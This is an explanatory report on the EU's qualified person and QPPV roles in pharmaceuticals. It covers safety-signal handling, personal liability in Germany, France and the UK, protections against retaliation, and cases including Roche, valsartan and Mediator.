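National authorities may also require a local contact person, who reports to the QPPV on pharmacovigilance even if someone else is their line manager. In Belgium, that person must be reachable at all hours, work on pharmacovigilance in the country and have the language skills to talk to local partners, according to EMA's *Information on the Member States requirement* (2024).

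### Liver failure over a weekend

A hypothetical Danish company sells a tablet to prevent migraine. The Commission authorised it for the whole EU, and in 14 months 90,000 people have taken it, for a combined 40,000 years of treatment. The label mentions raised liver enzymes but not liver failure. A physician in the safety department assists the company's QPPV, a pharmacist in Porto.

On Saturday morning, a doctor in Lyon calls the company's safety line, run by a contractor in Kraków. The doctor reports that a 34-year-old woman has acute liver failure after seven weeks on the tablets. That evening, a hospital pharmacist in Turin reports the same condition in a 51-year-old man. On Sunday, a nurse in Ghent writes that "a patient" on the medicine has liver failure.

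The contractor's staff first check whether each report has the four things that make it valid: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. The reports from Lyon and Turin have all four. The nurse did not give the patient's age, sex or initials, so the staff write back to ask. On Monday the nurse replies that the patient is a 60-year-old woman.

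All three cases are serious. Under Article 107 of the directive, the company must send serious cases to EudraVigilance within 15 days of learning about them, and non-serious cases from the EU within 90 days. The period starts when the contractor has a valid report, even at a weekend and even if the QPPV doesn't know about it yet. The first two reports are due on the Sunday 15 days later, and the one from Ghent on the Tuesday after that. The company must send a report even if its physician doubts that the tablets were the cause, though the physician can add that opinion to the report.

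The deadlines would allow the work to wait until Monday, but the contractor's procedure is to call the QPPV about any second case of liver failure. The QPPV has a database specialist search for similar cases on Sunday, and the company's own database contains none. On Monday, a search of EudraVigilance finds a fourth patient, whose doctor in Seville had reported the case to the Spanish authority. EMA expects companies to make such searches. Savvaidou, in *Impact of the EudraVigilance Signal Detection Pilot termination by MAHs*, specifies that companies should use EudraVigilance when they validate and evaluate signals. A signal is information that suggests a new link between a medicine and a reaction, or a new aspect of a known link, and that deserves further investigation.

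The physician finds that the woman in Lyon had also taken a large overdose of paracetamol, which alone can cause liver failure, and sets that case aside, leaving three. Suppose five in a million people develop such liver failure each year without this medicine. The company would then expect 40,000 × 5/1,000,000 = 0.2 cases among its patients. If the medicine did not cause liver failure, the chance of three or more cases would be 1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2²/2), or about 0.1 per cent.

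That evidence is strong enough to act on, but it is not proof. A company that watches a thousand similar pairs of medicines and reactions should expect about one cluster like this by chance. People with migraine may also take more painkillers than others, which would raise the expected number of cases. It is just as likely that the reported number is too low, because doctors don't report every reaction they see.

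On Tuesday the company's safety committee meets. The QPPV argues that this is an emerging safety issue, GVP's term for a problem that may need urgent attention from regulators. Under Module IX, a company should notify the authorities and EMA within three working days of recognising such an issue. The medical director would prefer to wait a week for two biopsies. The QPPV answers that the biopsies won't change the number of cases, and that if the committee decides to wait, the QPPV will inform EMA personally. The committee agrees to notify, and the QPPV writes to EMA on Wednesday.

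If the committee had concluded that the signal was real but not urgent, it would have had more discretion than a few years ago. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025) explains that, after the 2025 amendment, companies no longer have to send validated signals to the authorities on a separate form. They handle these signals in their own signal process, with Module IX as guidance. This reduces paperwork but makes the quality of that process, which the QPPV oversees, more important. Companies must still tell the authorities about new or changed risks.

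Next the company must decide what to propose for the label. The head of marketing suggests adding liver failure to the list of side effects. The QPPV and the physician want monthly blood tests and a rule against giving the tablets to anyone with liver disease. The chief executive chooses the stricter proposal and asks for an urgent safety restriction. If the authorities don't object within 24 hours, the restriction takes effect, and the company must apply within 15 days to change the marketing authorisation. EMA's committees assess the application and the Commission makes the final decision.

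| Question | Who decides | The QPPV's part |
|---|---|---|
| Is each report valid, and when is it due? | The contractor's staff, under a written procedure | Oversees |
| Should someone search the database on Sunday? | The QPPV | Decides |
| Could paracetamol explain the case in Lyon? | The physician | Oversees, relying on medical advice |
| Is this an emerging safety issue? | The safety committee | Advises |
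| Should EMA hear about the cases now? | The committee, but the QPPV can also inform EMA | Decides on their own message |
| What should the new label include? | The chief executive proposes and the Commission decides | Advises, and ensures that EMA gets full answers |
| Should the company keep selling the tablets? | The chief executive, unless the authorities intervene | Advises |

### Influence without a veto

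The company sold its tablets throughout. If the QPPV had wanted sales to stop, they could have told the chief executive and EMA, but they had no power to hold back the tablets. The QP at the factory could not have held them back either, because every tablet met its specification. Neither role includes the power to stop a medicine that is made to specification but turns out to be dangerous. That power belongs to the company's management and to the authorities, which can suspend or revoke a marketing authorisation.

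If a QP does nothing, the batch stays in quarantine, so a company that wants to sell a doubtful batch has to persuade its QP. But a QPPV who wants to restrict a medicine has to persuade the company or the regulator, because sales continue if the QPPV does nothing.

There are good reasons not to give the QPPV a veto. A QP's refusal usually affects one batch, which the QP can check against a written specification. Stopping a medicine affects everyone who takes it, including people with no good alternative, and requires weighing benefits against risks. Three liver failures among 90,000 people taking tablets for migraine might justify withdrawing the tablets from the market, but the same number among 90,000 people with an otherwise fatal cancer almost certainly would not. It is reasonable to leave that judgment to a public authority, which can hear from several experts and has to give reasons.

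This argument is weaker for the first few days, when the regulator may not know that there is anything to judge. EU law could have let the QPPV briefly suspend new shipments while the regulator looked at the evidence, but it does not. The QPPV's main protection against delay is therefore the ability to contact the regulator directly.

Module I goes further here than the rules on the QP. Its list of the QPPV's own tasks includes giving authorities "any other information relevant to the benefit-risk evaluation". The QPPV should also ensure a full and prompt response when an authority asks for more. The list is guidance, but Article 23 of the directive requires the company itself to report new information that might affect the assessment of a medicine. A QPPV who contacts EMA against a manager's wishes is therefore passing on information that the company was already legally required to provide.

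This line to the authority is useful only if the QPPV notices the problem and is willing to annoy their employer, and if someone there takes the message seriously. A QP's veto depends less on the regulator, because the company can't lawfully sell a batch without a QP's certificate, even if the regulator is slow or understaffed.

### What the 2026 legislation changes

The new legislation will probably change the QPPV's job less than the QP's. In its 2023 proposal, the Commission kept the core of Article 104, including the requirement to have a QPPV permanently available in the EU, and did not propose a veto. The compromise text also keeps the role, but companies should check the pharmacovigilance chapter of the published directive because some details may have changed.

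For centrally authorised medicines, the legal basis moves from Regulation 726/2004 to its successor, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026). EMA will continue under the new regulation, according to its recitals.

The QP's new residence rule and direct reports about decentralised sites bring that role closer to the QPPV's, but the two roles are still supervised differently. Article 154 of the Council of the EU's text, which applies only to the QPs who certify batches and not to QPPVs, requires member states to ensure that QPs fulfil their duties, either through administrative measures or by subjecting them to a professional code of conduct. It also allows a QP to be temporarily suspended once proceedings against them have begun.

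## What can happen to the person, and what protects them

The 2026 directive keeps the rule in Article 52 of Directive 2001/83/EC on enforcing a QP's duties. Member states choose between administrative measures and a professional code, and they may suspend a QP once proceedings begin. Article 52 sets no minimum penalty. It also does not limit the length of a suspension or require a hearing beforehand, so these safeguards depend on national law.

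Suspending someone this early protects patients while the authority investigates, but it hurts the QP before anyone has proved a breach. A salaried QP may be able to do other work for the company in the meantime, but a contractor who certifies batches for six small firms could lose most of their income in a week.

EU law has no equivalent for the QPPV. Under Article 111 of the directive, member states must ensure, where appropriate, that a marketing authorisation holder faces effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties if inspectors find that it has neglected pharmacovigilance. For centrally authorised medicines, Regulation (EC) No 658/2007 allows the Commission to fine the holder up to 5 per cent of its EU turnover, or up to €100 million for a company with €2 billion in EU sales. The holder can be fined for failing to have a QPPV, but neither law sets a fine for the QPPV.

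### Germany, France and the United Kingdom

Germany's Medicinal Products Act keeps the QP and adds a graduated-plan officer (*Stufenplanbeauftragter*), who does much the same job as the QPPV at national level. The officer is named after the plan that authorities and companies use to coordinate their response when a medicine turns out to be risky. According to the *FAQ "Pharmacovigilance"* from BfArM, the German medicines regulator, a company with only centrally authorised medicines does not need a graduated-plan officer because its QPPV takes on the tasks.

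France gives nearly all these responsibilities to one person, the responsible pharmacist (*pharmacien responsable*). The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020 but has QPs and a UK QPPV under rules derived from the EU directive. According to PharmaBoardroom's *The Pharma Legal Handbook*, the UK's exit legislation made the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, a stand-alone authority with tasks that EMA used to perform.

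| | Germany | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main offence or breach | Making or selling an unsafe or substandard medicine | Breaching the pharmacist's statutory duties, or causing death or injury | Making medicines outside the terms of the licence |
| Fault required | Intent or negligence | For harm caused indirectly, a deliberate breach of a specific safety rule or a serious fault | None stated for the licence holder; consent, connivance or neglect for its officers |
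| Maximum penalty for an individual | Three years in prison, or one for negligence; ten in particularly serious cases | For causing death, three years and €45,000, or five years and €75,000 if the breach was deliberate | Two years in prison and an unlimited fine |
| Who can suspend or strike off | The state authority, through the company's licence; for pharmacists, also the authority that licenses them to practise | The Order of Pharmacists, up to a permanent ban | The MHRA can bar a QP; the General Pharmaceutical Council can strike off a pharmacist |
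| Does the regulator approve the appointment? | It confirms or rejects the QP but only records the graduated-plan officer | It records the appointment | It names the QP in the licence, and the company notifies later changes |

The German prison terms come from LawEuro's *Penal provisions and provisions on administrative fines. Medicinal Products Act* (2021), an English copy of the penal sections. The French terms are the general criminal code's penalties for causing death, because the penalties in the public health code vary by duty. The British maximum is the one in force in 2018.

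### Germany punishes carelessness

In Germany the regulator assesses a QP's reliability as well as their diplomas. Under section 14 of the Act, in the official translation published by juris, the authority may refuse a manufacturing authorisation if the QP is not sufficiently reliable or cannot permanently meet their obligations. If either problem arises later, the authority can revoke or suspend the company's authorisation. A company that changes its QP must notify the authority in advance, and the authority can confirm or reject the new one, according to the town of Weil am Rhein. In Hamburg, a company that makes medicines without a confirmed QP risks a fine, according to FIM-Portal's *Notification of the competent person according to §14 Drugs Act Confirmation*.

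Under the Act, it is a crime to make or sell a medicine whose quality falls significantly short because somebody departed from recognised pharmaceutical rules. There is no separate crime of failing as a QP, but the Act counts releasing a product as manufacturing, so a QP who carelessly releases such a batch can personally commit the crime. A negligent offence can bring up to a year in prison. A deliberate offence that endangers many people, or exposes one person to a risk of death, normally carries one to ten years.

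Personal liability also matters more in Germany because courts there can convict the QP, the plant manager or a director of a crime, but not the company. The company can only receive an administrative fine and lose its profits from the offence. The fine can reach €10 million for a deliberate crime by a senior manager.

The graduated-plan officer faces less liability. The Act makes it an administrative offence to do the job without the required qualifications or to obstruct an inspection. It places many of the other relevant duties, such as running a pharmacovigilance system and keeping the master file, on the company. Germany's Administrative Offences Act, in the World Intellectual Property Organization's translation, extends liability to people who act on a company's behalf, including anyone the owner has expressly told to carry out the company's duties on their own responsibility. That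 describes many graduated-plan officers fairly well. The maximum fine is €25,000, or €12,500 for negligence.

### France puts the pharmacist in the boardroom

The French responsible pharmacist must hold one of the company's top offices, such as chief executive or deputy chief executive. Perroy (2017), in *Le pharmacien responsable de l'exploitant*, warns foreign parent companies not to confuse this person with the QP of EU law, whose role is tied to a manufacturing site. The responsible pharmacist organises and supervises manufacture, advertising, pharmacovigilance, distribution and recalls, and has the final say in France on whether to recall a batch.

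In March 2016 the French regulator, ANSM, and the Order of Pharmacists wrote to the heads of pharmaceutical companies because they kept hearing concerns about how firms treated these pharmacists. They reminded the companies that the pharmacist must be able to decide independently on products and pharmaceutical activities. They added that this independence comes with personal liability, since the pharmacist is liable in civil and criminal law for these tasks and can face disciplinary proceedings. This does not remove the company's own joint liability.

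A court can convict the company, its executives, the pharmacist, or any combination of them. Perroy explains that delegating a task rarely transfers liability to the person who performed it, since legislators gave one person full responsibility to prevent it from being spread across the company. ANSM can also bring a disciplinary case before the Order, which can ban the pharmacist from practice for life.

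This is harsh on someone who depends on a parent company abroad. The French company must immediately tell ANSM if any country restricts one of its medicines, but the parent may hear about the restriction first and forget to pass it on. French criminal law is more lenient towards individuals who only indirectly caused a death or injury. They are guilty only if they deliberately broke a specific safety rule, or if their serious fault exposed others to a grave danger they could not have been unaware of. Ordinary carelessness is enough to convict the company, and its maximum fine is five times an individual's.

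### Britain mostly regulates the QP through the company

In *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012*, most of the rules on QPs apply to the company that holds the manufacturer's licence. The company must always have a QP available and may not let anyone act as one unless the licence names them or the company has notified the MHRA. If the MHRA concludes that a QP lacks the right qualifications or is failing in their duties, it must notify the company that the person may not act as a QP. Under British law, the MHRA must first give both the company and the QP a chance to respond, which Article 52 does not require.

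An individual's criminal liability depends mainly on their position. When a company commits an offence, a director, secretary or "other similar officer" is also guilty if they consented to it, connived in it or caused it by neglect. A QP who sits on the board can therefore be convicted for carelessness, but one two levels below the board normally cannot. A prosecutor could still charge the more junior QP as an accomplice if they knew what was going on.

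*The Human Medicines Regulations 2012* also give a company a defence if it broke a rule on packaging, leaflets or advertising because of someone else's mistake. The company must prove that it took all due care and that the other person was at fault, and a court can convict that person instead. At least seven clear days before the hearing, the company must give the prosecutor what it knows about the person's identity. A company could use this defence against a QP who approved the wrong leaflet. The defence doesn't cover manufacture outside the licence, so a company can't use it to blame its QP for a contaminated batch.

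The professional bodies for British biologists, pharmacists and chemists assess most QPs and publish a code of practice for them. The code advises a QP under undue pressure to consult their professional body in confidence, preferably after telling their employer. The bodies can expel a member who breaks it. Membership gives a company an easy way to show that its QP is qualified, but a chemist who loses it can still prove their degree and experience in another way. A pharmacist whom the General Pharmaceutical Council strikes off also loses the right to work as a pharmacist.

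The UK QPPV may be hard to prosecute. According to *Guidance on qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance* (2023), this person can live anywhere in the UK, the EU or the European Economic Area, provided the company also has a contact person in the UK. Prosecuting a QPPV who lives in Porto would mean extraditing them, which is a lot of effort for most breaches of pharmacovigilance rules.

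### One careless signature under three laws

Writers on the industry often call QPs "personally liable" without saying what they are liable for. Suppose a QP certifies a batch without opening the laboratory report, which shows twice the permitted amount of an impurity. The company sells the batch and nobody falls ill, but an inspector finds the report a year later.

In Germany, the QP could go to prison for up to a year if the impurity significantly reduced the medicine's quality, although a first offender would more likely pay a fine. In Britain, the company may have committed an offence, and the MHRA can bar the QP. The QP probably committed no crime unless they are an officer of the company, because an accomplice has to know the relevant facts and this QP never read the report. In France, even if a deputy signed, the responsible pharmacist may have to explain to the Order why the company's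 procedures let anyone certify without reading the report. They could not face prosecution for causing injury, because no one was hurt.

So German QPs and French responsible pharmacists are personally liable, although for different things. The claim is much weaker for ordinary British QPs, who risk their jobs and careers far more than a conviction, and weakest for QPPVs. This comparison covers only the statutes on medicines. If a patient dies, all three countries also have general crimes of causing death, and in Britain causing death by gross negligence can carry a life sentence.

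### Who pays

Injured patients rarely need to sue the QP, because EU product liability law lets them claim from the producer of a defective product without proving fault. Article 47a of the directive confirms that manufacturing authorisation holders count as producers for this purpose. A new product liability directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and keeps the manufacturer as the party mainly liable. A patient who sued a QP would usually have to prove negligence and then collect from someone with far less money than the manufacturer.

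German law also requires companies that sell medicines to have cover for compensating injured patients, and selling without it is a crime punishable by up to one year in prison. The directive's articles on the QP don't require cover for claims against the QP, so whether a QP has an indemnity or insurance policy depends on what they negotiate.

The larger civil risk comes from the company, which may want its QP to pay for a recall. German labour courts limit such claims. An employee pays nothing for slight negligence, a share of the loss for ordinary negligence, and usually all of it for gross negligence or intent. A self-employed QP can't count on that limit and needs a cap in the contract or professional indemnity insurance. The batch in the earlier warm pallet example was worth €2 million, more than many contractors would earn in ten years. An employed QP should also check whether the company's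 directors and officers insurance covers them, because a policy written for the board may leave out a QP who does not sit on it.

Criminal fines are harder to insure, but an employer may still pay them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1990 that paying someone else's criminal fine is not the offence of obstructing punishment. Britain's Companies Act 2006 prohibits a company from indemnifying its directors against criminal fines and regulatory penalties, but the ban does not cover a QP who is not a director. A legislator who wants individuals to face a personal penalty therefore can't rely on fines alone.

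### What the company owes its QP

The directive gives the QP two modest protections. One is the company's duty under Article 46(e) to enable them to do their job. If a QP has no access to batch records or no time to read them, an inspector can find the company at fault, which can ultimately put its licence at risk. The article does not give the QP a claim for compensation. British law is slightly more specific about the duty, requiring the company to provide at all times the staff, premises and equipment the QP needs.

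Article 46(c), the rule on unexpected replacements, can also help protect the QP. A company that suddenly dismisses its QP for refusing a batch has to tell the regulator immediately, and an alert inspector may call the QP to ask what happened. But the article doesn't require the company to give a reason or the regulator to ask for one. The company can also give the QP three months' notice and announce the successor in advance, so that the regulator sees an ordinary change of staff.

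German law also gives the QP and the graduated-plan officer some protection against self-incrimination. According to juris's translation, they must support inspectors and give them information, and they can be fined for refusing. But they may decline to answer a question if the answer could expose them or a close relative to prosecution. This is fair, but it can make it harder for inspectors to learn why a bad batch left the factory. The QP often knows the cause better than anyone else, and the threat of prison gives them a reason to keep silent.

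French law gives the person the most help inside the company. The responsible pharmacist takes part in management deliberations that affect their tasks, according to French Business Law's *Article R5124-36*, an English version of the public health code. If they disagree with management about how to apply public health rules, they must inform the head of ANSM, the French medicines regulator. This duty helps protect pharmacists who report a disagreement, because they can tell the chief executive that the law required it.

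### Can a company dismiss a QP for refusing to sign?

The QP decides whether to certify, but nothing in the directive's articles on the QP expressly prevents the company from dismissing a QP who refuses. The rules on the QPPV have the same gap, though EMA asks for the departing QPPV's signature, which makes a forced exit easier to notice.

General law provides some protection. In Germany, an employer may not penalise an employee for lawfully exercising their rights, and larger firms need an acceptable reason to dismiss established staff. In France, a responsible pharmacist whose appointment ends or is not renewed can ask the Order for an opinion on whether they breached their duties, under French Business Law's *Article R5124-37*. The Order hears both sides before it answers. A favourable opinion may help the pharmacist's reputation, but it does not give them their job back. Being a company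 officer gives the pharmacist more influence, but it may also make them easier to remove than an ordinary employee, since shareholders can generally replace the people who run their company.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, (EU) 2019/1937, is the strongest protection that applies in every member state. It covers breaches of EU medicines law and protects contractors and company officers as well as employees. It prohibits employers from dismissing, demoting or otherwise retaliating against someone who reports a breach. If a person shows in court that they made a report and were then dismissed, the employer has to prove that it had other grounds for the dismissal.

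But the directive protects people who report breaches, and refusing to sign is not the same as reporting. Suppose the QP in the warm-pallet example refuses because the factory has no data on vials stored above 8 °C. The company leaves the batch in quarantine, as the law requires, and dismisses the QP a month later for being "overcautious". No breach has occurred, and possibly none was likely. The QP would have much more to show a court if they had written to management that selling the batch would break the law and that someone was pressing them to certify it, because that message could count as an internal report.

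### Roles with an explicit protection

EU legislators have written stronger clauses for comparable roles. Article 15 of the Medical Devices Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, requires manufacturers to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person ensures, among other things, that the manufacturer properly checks its devices before releasing them and reports serious incidents, so the job combines parts of the QP's and the QPPV's. Under the same article, they must suffer "no disadvantage" within the organisation for properly fulfilling their duties, whether or not they are an employee. That would cover a lost bonus or a move to a worse office as well as dismissal.

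Data protection officers, who monitor how an organisation handles personal data, have even more protection. Under Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they must not receive instructions about how to do their tasks, they report directly to the highest level of management, and their employer may not dismiss or penalise them for performing those tasks. Member states can go further. In *Leistritz* (2022), the Court of Justice accepted a German rule that a company may dismiss its data protection officer only for a serious reason, even if the dismissal is unrelated to the officer's tasks, as long as the rule does not undermine the GDPR's aims, for instance by preventing the removal of an officer who can no longer do the job properly.

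| Role | Can block a product or activity? | Explicit EU protection against retaliation in the role? |
|---|---|---|
| QP | Yes, a batch | No |
| QPPV | No | No |
| Person responsible for regulatory compliance (devices) | Not expressly | Yes, against any disadvantage |
| Data protection officer | No | Yes, against dismissal and penalties |

EU law protects the QP least, even though a QP's refusal costs the company most. This is probably due more to history than to a deliberate choice. Legislators created the QP role in 1975, decades before they wrote the other two clauses, and later kept the old wording. The Commission's 2023 reform proposal did not add a protective clause for QPs either.

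Data protection officers also need less protection in one respect. EU data protection authorities have said in their guidelines that these officers aren't personally responsible for their organisation's breaches of the GDPR. An officer who advises against a project can record the advice and let management overrule them, whereas a German QP who gives in and signs may be committing a crime. Both the employer and the prosecutor can punish a QP, and without a rule against dismissal, the employer can usually act sooner.

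In December 2025 the Commission proposed simpler rules for medical devices. Among other changes, they would drop the detailed qualification requirements for the device role and, for small firms that hire someone from outside, relax the duty to have that person permanently available. This would save small manufacturers money, but it would also make it easier to appoint someone who knows little about the product and rarely visits, and a ban on retaliation does not help much if that person never learns enough to object.

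## Cases and inspections that tested the roles

### Roche and the reports nobody assessed

A QPPV can act only on the safety information they receive. In 2012, British inspectors learned that the Swiss company Roche had collected about 80,000 reports in the United States without checking whether they described suspected adverse reactions that it had to pass on to EU authorities. The reports came from a programme that helped patients with insurance cover and medicine shipments, and whose staff also heard about illnesses and deaths. The programme dated back to 1997, according to Fox News' *European Union clears Roche drugs after probe into lax safety reports*. EMA's *European Medicines Agency acts on deficiencies in Roche medicines-safety reporting* states that 15,161 of the reports concerned patients who had died. Wise (2012), in the BMJ article *European drug agency criticises Roche for failing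 to report adverse reactions*, wrote that the reports were missing from Roche's global safety database.

The number of deaths is less alarming than it looks, because the programme recorded every death among its participants, whatever the cause, and some participants were taking cancer medicines. Doctors may also have reported some of the same cases to the authorities. But without reading the reports, Roche could not rule out that one of its medicines had caused some of the deaths. The inspectors also found problems with how the company had evaluated and reported some 23,000 suspected reactions from its ordinary reporting systems and some 600 from clinical trials.

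EMA and the Commission did not mention the QPPV in their public notices, so it is unclear what the QPPV knew. A QPPV who knew about the programme should have had its reports assessed, and one who did not know lacked the overview that the job requires, although the company may have been more to blame for that. More than one person may have held the role in those 15 years. Module I, which gives the QPPV a broad right of access to information, took effect in July 2012, a few weeks after the inspectors wrote their report.

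The MHRA found the problem during a routine inspection. At the Commission's request, EMA then opened an infringement procedure against Roche covering 19 centrally authorised medicines (*European Medicines Agency starts infringement procedure to investigate Roche's alleged non-compliance*, 2012). The procedure took more than five years. According to EMA's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*, EMA finished a first report in April 2014, the Commission sent the file back for further inquiry in July 2015, and EMA delivered its final report in July 2016.

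The European Commission closed the case "without penalty" on 15 December 2017 (*Pharma investigations*, 2017). It was the first case under the 2007 regulation that lets the Commission fine companies. According to the law firm VBB's *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017), the Commission was satisfied because Roche had accepted the findings, fixed the deficiencies and made a long-term commitment to improve. Neither authority announced any measure against an individual.

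Roche had to evaluate all 80,000 reports and change how it processed new ones. EMA's safety committee reviewed the missing data and found no important new safety concerns, according to *European Medicines Agency finalises review of medicines concerned by Roche pharmacovigilance inspection*. Nobody could have known this while the reports were unread.

VBB welcomed the outcome as pragmatic. That view has some merit, because a company that expects leniency for cooperating has less reason to hide a backlog from inspectors. But if 15 years of unread reports lead to no fine, a finance director may reasonably conclude that hiring staff to read them can wait. We can learn little from the case about personal liability, because no authority tried to impose it.

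### Valsartan and the impurity that was not on the specification

Valsartan is a medicine for high blood pressure and heart failure. Many companies in Europe bought the active substance from Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese manufacturer. In November 2011, Zhejiang Huahai approved a new production process that used the solvent dimethylformamide, which can release dimethylamine. Workers later added sodium nitrite to destroy a leftover reagent. In acid, dimethylamine and nitrite can form N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which probably causes cancer in humans.

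The active substance contained about 60 parts per million of NDMA on average. The highest daily dose, 320 mg, therefore contained about 19 micrograms of NDMA, 200 times the limit of 96 nanograms a day that regulators later applied. EMA estimated that if 100,000 people took this dose every day for six years, the NDMA would cause about 22 extra cancers over their lifetimes.

QPs across the EU certified these tablets for years. The tablets met their specification, which set no limit for NDMA because neither the companies nor the regulators had expected it to form. QPs would also have struggled to work this out, because European rules let the maker of an active substance show the details of its process to the authorities in confidence, without giving them to the company that makes the tablets. The authorities, who had therefore seen more of the chemistry than most QPs, also missed the problem.

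However, Zhejiang Huahai's chromatograms, graphs on which each substance in a sample shows up as a peak, did contain a clue. Those for valsartan from the new process had an unidentified peak in the area where NDMA appears, and the US Food and Drug Administration criticised the company over this in a warning letter of November 2018. A customer's complaint in June 2018 about an unknown peak led to the discovery of the NDMA. An auditor working for a European company might have asked about the peak years earlier. But a QP who reads in the audit report that the laboratory's records are in order has no particular reason to ask for the graphs.

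National authorities recalled the tablets in July 2018. In September, European inspectors declared the factory non-compliant with GMP for valsartan. These measures affected the factory and its customers rather than the QPs who had signed. Punishing the QPs would have been hard to justify, because the threat of prison does not help anyone test for a substance nobody has thought of. At most, the threat might make a QP more insistent about unexplained results.

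EMA and the national authorities published a lessons-learned report in June 2020. Its recommendations included better guidance on impurities and clearer responsibilities for the companies in a supply chain. Companies also had to check their other chemically synthesised medicines for nitrosamines, the family that includes NDMA.

Inspectors were still implementing the recommendations on GMP in 2024, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2025). That year they also published guidance on how a QP should trace the supply chain before releasing a batch. The next edition, EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026), lists revised guidance on auditing makers of active substances and on the QP declaration, in which a QP vouches that the active substance is made to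 GMP. EMA does not attribute these documents to valsartan, but they deal with the part of the job where the QPs had the least information.

### Signing again after the inspectors had objected

A less famous British case is a better test of the QP's veto. It concerned patient information leaflets, which companies must update when regulators approve a new warning. MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* (2023) describes an unnamed company that kept certifying batches with old leaflets well after the deadline for using the new ones. Inspectors graded this as critical, their most serious category. When they returned in 2021 or 2022, the company was still doing it, and its website also had an old leaflet.

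At least one QP must have signed for these packs. The hazard was known this time, because inspectors had already told the company at the first inspection that it was in breach. Checking the version of a leaflet takes minutes and requires no chemistry. MHRA did not publish what the QP knew or why they signed. The QP may have relied on a packaging department that had the wrong version on file, or worried that refusing would leave patients without the medicine, which can be worse for them than an old leaflet. Neither reason would be a good excuse after the first critical finding.

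MHRA graded the repeat as critical again and did not report a penalty for the company or the QP. It published the case without names in a collection of statistics, so other QPs could learn what had happened but not whether anyone had lost their job.

The same collection has cases closer to the QPPV's work. One company failed to send EU authorities its periodic safety reports on four active substances, after an earlier inspection had found the same failure for two. Another was about to launch a medicine that needed a pregnancy prevention programme. It was already failing to run one properly for a related product, which it attributed to a lack of resources. A QPPV can point out a staff shortage but usually doesn't control the budget.

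### Prosecutors, companies and individuals

The MHRA spent more than four years on a criminal investigation of GlaxoSmithKline over the antidepressant Seroxat. The company had run trials in children and adolescents, whom doctors sometimes treated with Seroxat although it was not licensed for them. The results suggested that it did not work well at that age and raised the risk of suicidal behaviour. GlaxoSmithKline gave the data to the MHRA in May 2003, and within weeks the agency advised doctors not to use Seroxat in patients under 18. It then investigated whether the company should have handed over the data earlier.

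In March 2008 the MHRA announced that there would be no prosecution. It thought the company could and should have reported sooner, but the law at the time did not clearly require companies to report safety results from trials outside a medicine's licensed use. The government then tightened the rules. The MHRA aimed its public criticism at the company, so it is hard to say what the QPPV knew or advised. A named individual would probably have escaped prosecution too, because nobody can be convicted of breaching a duty that the law does not clearly impose.

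France did convict an individual over Mediator, a medicine that damaged heart valves. The French company Servier sold it from 1976, officially for people with diabetes, but many people used it to lose weight. About five million people took it, and estimates of the deaths range from several hundred to about 2,000. Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, collected cases and pressed the authorities to act, and sales stopped in November 2009. Government inspectors concluded in January 2011 that the authorities could have withdrawn the medicine in 1999.

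In March 2021 a criminal court in Paris convicted Servier of aggravated deception and of causing deaths and injuries. It also fined the medicines regulator for reacting too slowly. Jean-Philippe Seta, the company's former second-in-command, received a four-year suspended prison sentence. In December 2023 the appeal court ruled that he must serve one of those years, which he could do with an electronic tag. It also ordered Servier to pay health insurers more than €400 million.

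Seta's conviction shows that a court can hold an individual in a medicines company criminally liable, although it took more than a decade. But the court convicted him as a top manager under general criminal law, which it could have done even if no statutory safety role existed. France's responsible pharmacists have more formal power than a QPPV, but that did not get Mediator withdrawn in time. The person who raised the alarm was an outsider who treated patients and whose employer did not sell the medicine.

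After the scandal, France replaced its medicines regulator with ANSM and tightened the rules on conflicts of interest. The EU amended its pharmacovigilance law again in 2012. One of the changes requires companies to tell the authorities why they are withdrawing a medicine, which makes it harder for them to present a safety problem as a commercial decision.

French prosecutors have also charged pharmacists involved in manufacture. In the 1980s, doctors treated children of short stature with growth hormone extracted from the glands of corpses, and more than 100 of the patients later died of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. The defendants included pharmacists from the Paris hospital pharmacy that turned the extract into finished vials. In January 2009 the court acquitted everyone still on trial, largely because it did not accept that they could have known of the danger at the time. European QPs who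 signed for valsartan would have had much the same defence.

These cases can't show how often authorities punish QPs, QPPVs or responsible pharmacists. Article 52 of the directive does not require authorities to publish a QP's suspension. Britain's pharmacy regulator publishes disciplinary decisions, but a QP who trained as a chemist would not appear among them. A company can also replace a QPPV after a bad inspection without publicly explaining why. A low number of published sanctions could therefore mean that authorities rarely act against individuals, or that they often punish them without publicity.

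### What inspectors find

Inspection figures cover many more companies than the famous cases, but they contain little information about the two roles. The most useful count of findings about the QPPV comes from MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* for the year to March 2013. Two of the 18 critical findings concerned the QPPV's responsibilities, as did about six of the 162 major ones. Eight of the critical findings were about out-of-date safety information for doctors and patients, the same kind of failure as the old leaflets.

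The MHRA's 2021/22 report places the QPPV's role under oversight and governance, which is part of a larger category for the quality system. That larger category accounted for a quarter of all findings, but the report does not show how many of these concerned the QPPV.

| Inspections | Number | Share with a critical finding | Findings on the QP or QPPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK pharmacovigilance, 2012/13 | 55 | 24% | 2 critical, about 6 major |
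| UK pharmacovigilance, 2021/22 | 32 | 19% | Not counted separately |
| UK pharmacovigilance, 2022/23 | 17 | At most 24% (4 critical findings) | Not counted separately |
| EU pharmacovigilance, at the request of EMA's human medicines committee, 2024 | 10 | 0% | Not among the three most common areas |
| UK GMP, 2013 | 630 | 3% | Not counted separately |
| UK GMP, 2019 | 258 | Not published as a share (137 critical deficiencies) | Annex 16 was the fourth most cited annex, but no critical deficiency cited it |

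*A Deeper Dive into the MHRA Good Pharmacovigilance Practice (GPvP) Inspection Metrics* (Ahmad, 2024) reports the figures for 2022/23, which come from a conference. The MHRA's own page, *Pharmacovigilance inspection metrics, 2009 to present*, stops at 2021/22.

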